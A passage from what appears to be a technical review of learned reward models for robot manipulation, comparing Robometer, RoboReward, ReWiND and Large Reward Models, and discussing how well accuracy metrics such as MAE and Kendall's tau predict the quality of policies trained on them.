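Robometer trained better policies than RoboReward, which is consistent with its better ranking of attempts on new recordings (Kendall's tau of 0.64 against 0.50). But the way the scores were used also favoured Robometer, which has a separate output trained to detect success at each frame. RoboReward is meant to grade complete episodes, and Liang and colleagues had it grade unfinished ones. The larger version of RoboReward had worked much better in Lee and colleagues' own experiment, where it gave one grade at the end of each episode. How well a reward model trains a policy depends partly on whether the training procedure uses the kind of score the model was trained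 to give.

### When a person confirms success

In the ReWiND experiments, Zhang and colleagues avoided false success verdicts by having a person confirm each success. Each confirmed success added a bonus to the learned reward. They report that ReWiND doubled the performance of earlier methods on new simulated tasks and improved pretrained policies on a real two-armed robot by a factor of five.

They considered replacing the person with a threshold on the learned score, but the range of scores varied too much between new tasks. Suppose the score rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 during a successful push of a mug, and from 0.1 to 0.5 while a door closes. A threshold of 0.6 would never detect that the door is closed, and a threshold of 0.45 would accept a mug less than halfway to its goal. Both videos have a perfect rank correlation with time, so the correlation doesn't reveal this problem.

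The gains are good evidence that ReWiND's scores can guide a robot towards success on a new task. They are weaker evidence that the scores are accurate near the end of an attempt, because the person's bonus could compensate for errors there. The same applies to Video-Language Critic, whose policies received a correct success signal from the simulator.

### Large errors and better policies

A reward model can have a large average error and still improve a policy. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models from Qwen3-VL 8B, using data from 24 sources. One predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal, one predicts progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and one predicts whether the task is complete.

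The improvement over the original VLM on held-out data was modest. The progress model's MAE fell from 0.378 to 0.302, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 13.1% to 13.9%. For comparing two frames, Kendall's tau rose from 0.257 to 0.296. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.296 would mean the trained model orders about 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The trained model's MAE of 0.302 may be worse than that of a model that ignores the image. The training frames were spread evenly over the eleven levels of progress. If the test frames were too, a model that always answered 0.5 would have an MAE of 0.273.

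A constant reward can't teach a policy which action is better, but trained reward models can. Wu and colleagues used three of them to refine a policy, first trained by imitation, on simulated tasks the reward models hadn't been trained on. All three raised the average success rate, and the progress model raised it most. The researchers also used the progress scores to weight recorded behaviour when training policies on two real robots. This worked better than ordinary imitation in all four tasks.

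The held-out test used each frame's position in time as the correct answer, so some of the measured error probably reflects uneven progress rather than misjudgement by the reward model. Training can also average out some of the noise in the scores. If scores are noisy but somewhat higher in better situations, a policy that receives many of them can still learn to act better. The mean absolute error (MAE) includes all of that noise and doesn't show whether better situations get higher scores.

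### How far to trust accuracy as a proxy

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that progress on their benchmark is "a meaningful proxy for real-world usefulness" is broader than the evidence supports. Held-out accuracy seems to be a good guide for choosing between versions of one model on a known set of tasks. There is much less support for using it to choose between different models in a new setting, because Lee and colleagues' real-robot evidence consists of two models on two tasks.

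The training algorithm may also have made reward accuracy look like a more reliable predictor of policy success. Both Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, in the experiments with the dish rack, used DSRL, an algorithm that leaves the pretrained policy unchanged. That policy turns random noise into arm movements, and DSRL learns which noise to feed it. The robot can therefore make only movements the pretrained policy could already produce, which gives it fewer ways to exploit the reward than a policy trained from scratch. The 45 false verdicts show that this doesn't prevent exploitation, but a less restricted policy might exploit worse errors.

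Different measures of accuracy also give conflicting results. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data alone and tested it on RoboRewardBench. The table compares this version with the two RoboReward models by MAE on that benchmark and by tau on the new recordings.

| Model | MAE (lower is better) | Kendall's tau (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.47 |
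| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.50 |

RoboReward 8B has the lowest error (MAE) but ranks attempts worst, while Robometer ranks them best (tau), so the choice of reward model depends on the metric. Liang and colleagues used the smaller RoboReward model in their policy experiments because it had done best among the earlier models in their tests. It is unknown whether the larger one would have trained a better policy.

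Counting false verdicts during training is more direct than any of these measures because it uses the policy's own attempts. A person has to watch the attempts, but the count for the bowl task covers only 69 success verdicts. The count can also reveal errors that a fixed test set doesn't cover, such as a high grade for an object that happens to be in the dish rack. It can't replace a held-out test for choosing a model in advance, because there is nothing to count until the policy starts training.

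### Changing the words during training

These policy experiments generally used one description for each new task. Zhang and colleagues used generated rewordings to train the reward model, but the robot then practised a new task under a single command. Liang and colleagues gave their robot one fixed instruction per stage. The results therefore show how reward errors affect a policy, but not how much of the effect comes from the wording.

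Two experiments described earlier come closer to testing how rewording a command affects a policy trained on the reward. Nair and colleagues reworded commands, but their planner only ranked outcomes, and no policy learned from the scores. Gumbsch and colleagues trained separate policies under different instructions, but most of the new instructions weren't paraphrases because they added criteria for success.

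The real-robot experiment of Lee and colleagues would allow a cleaner test, because their policy received its goal as an image and only the reward model received the words. Training the policy under "pull the drawer out" and again under "open the drawer" would change the reward but not the policy's input. Any consistent difference in success over repeated runs would then come from the reward model's response to the wording.
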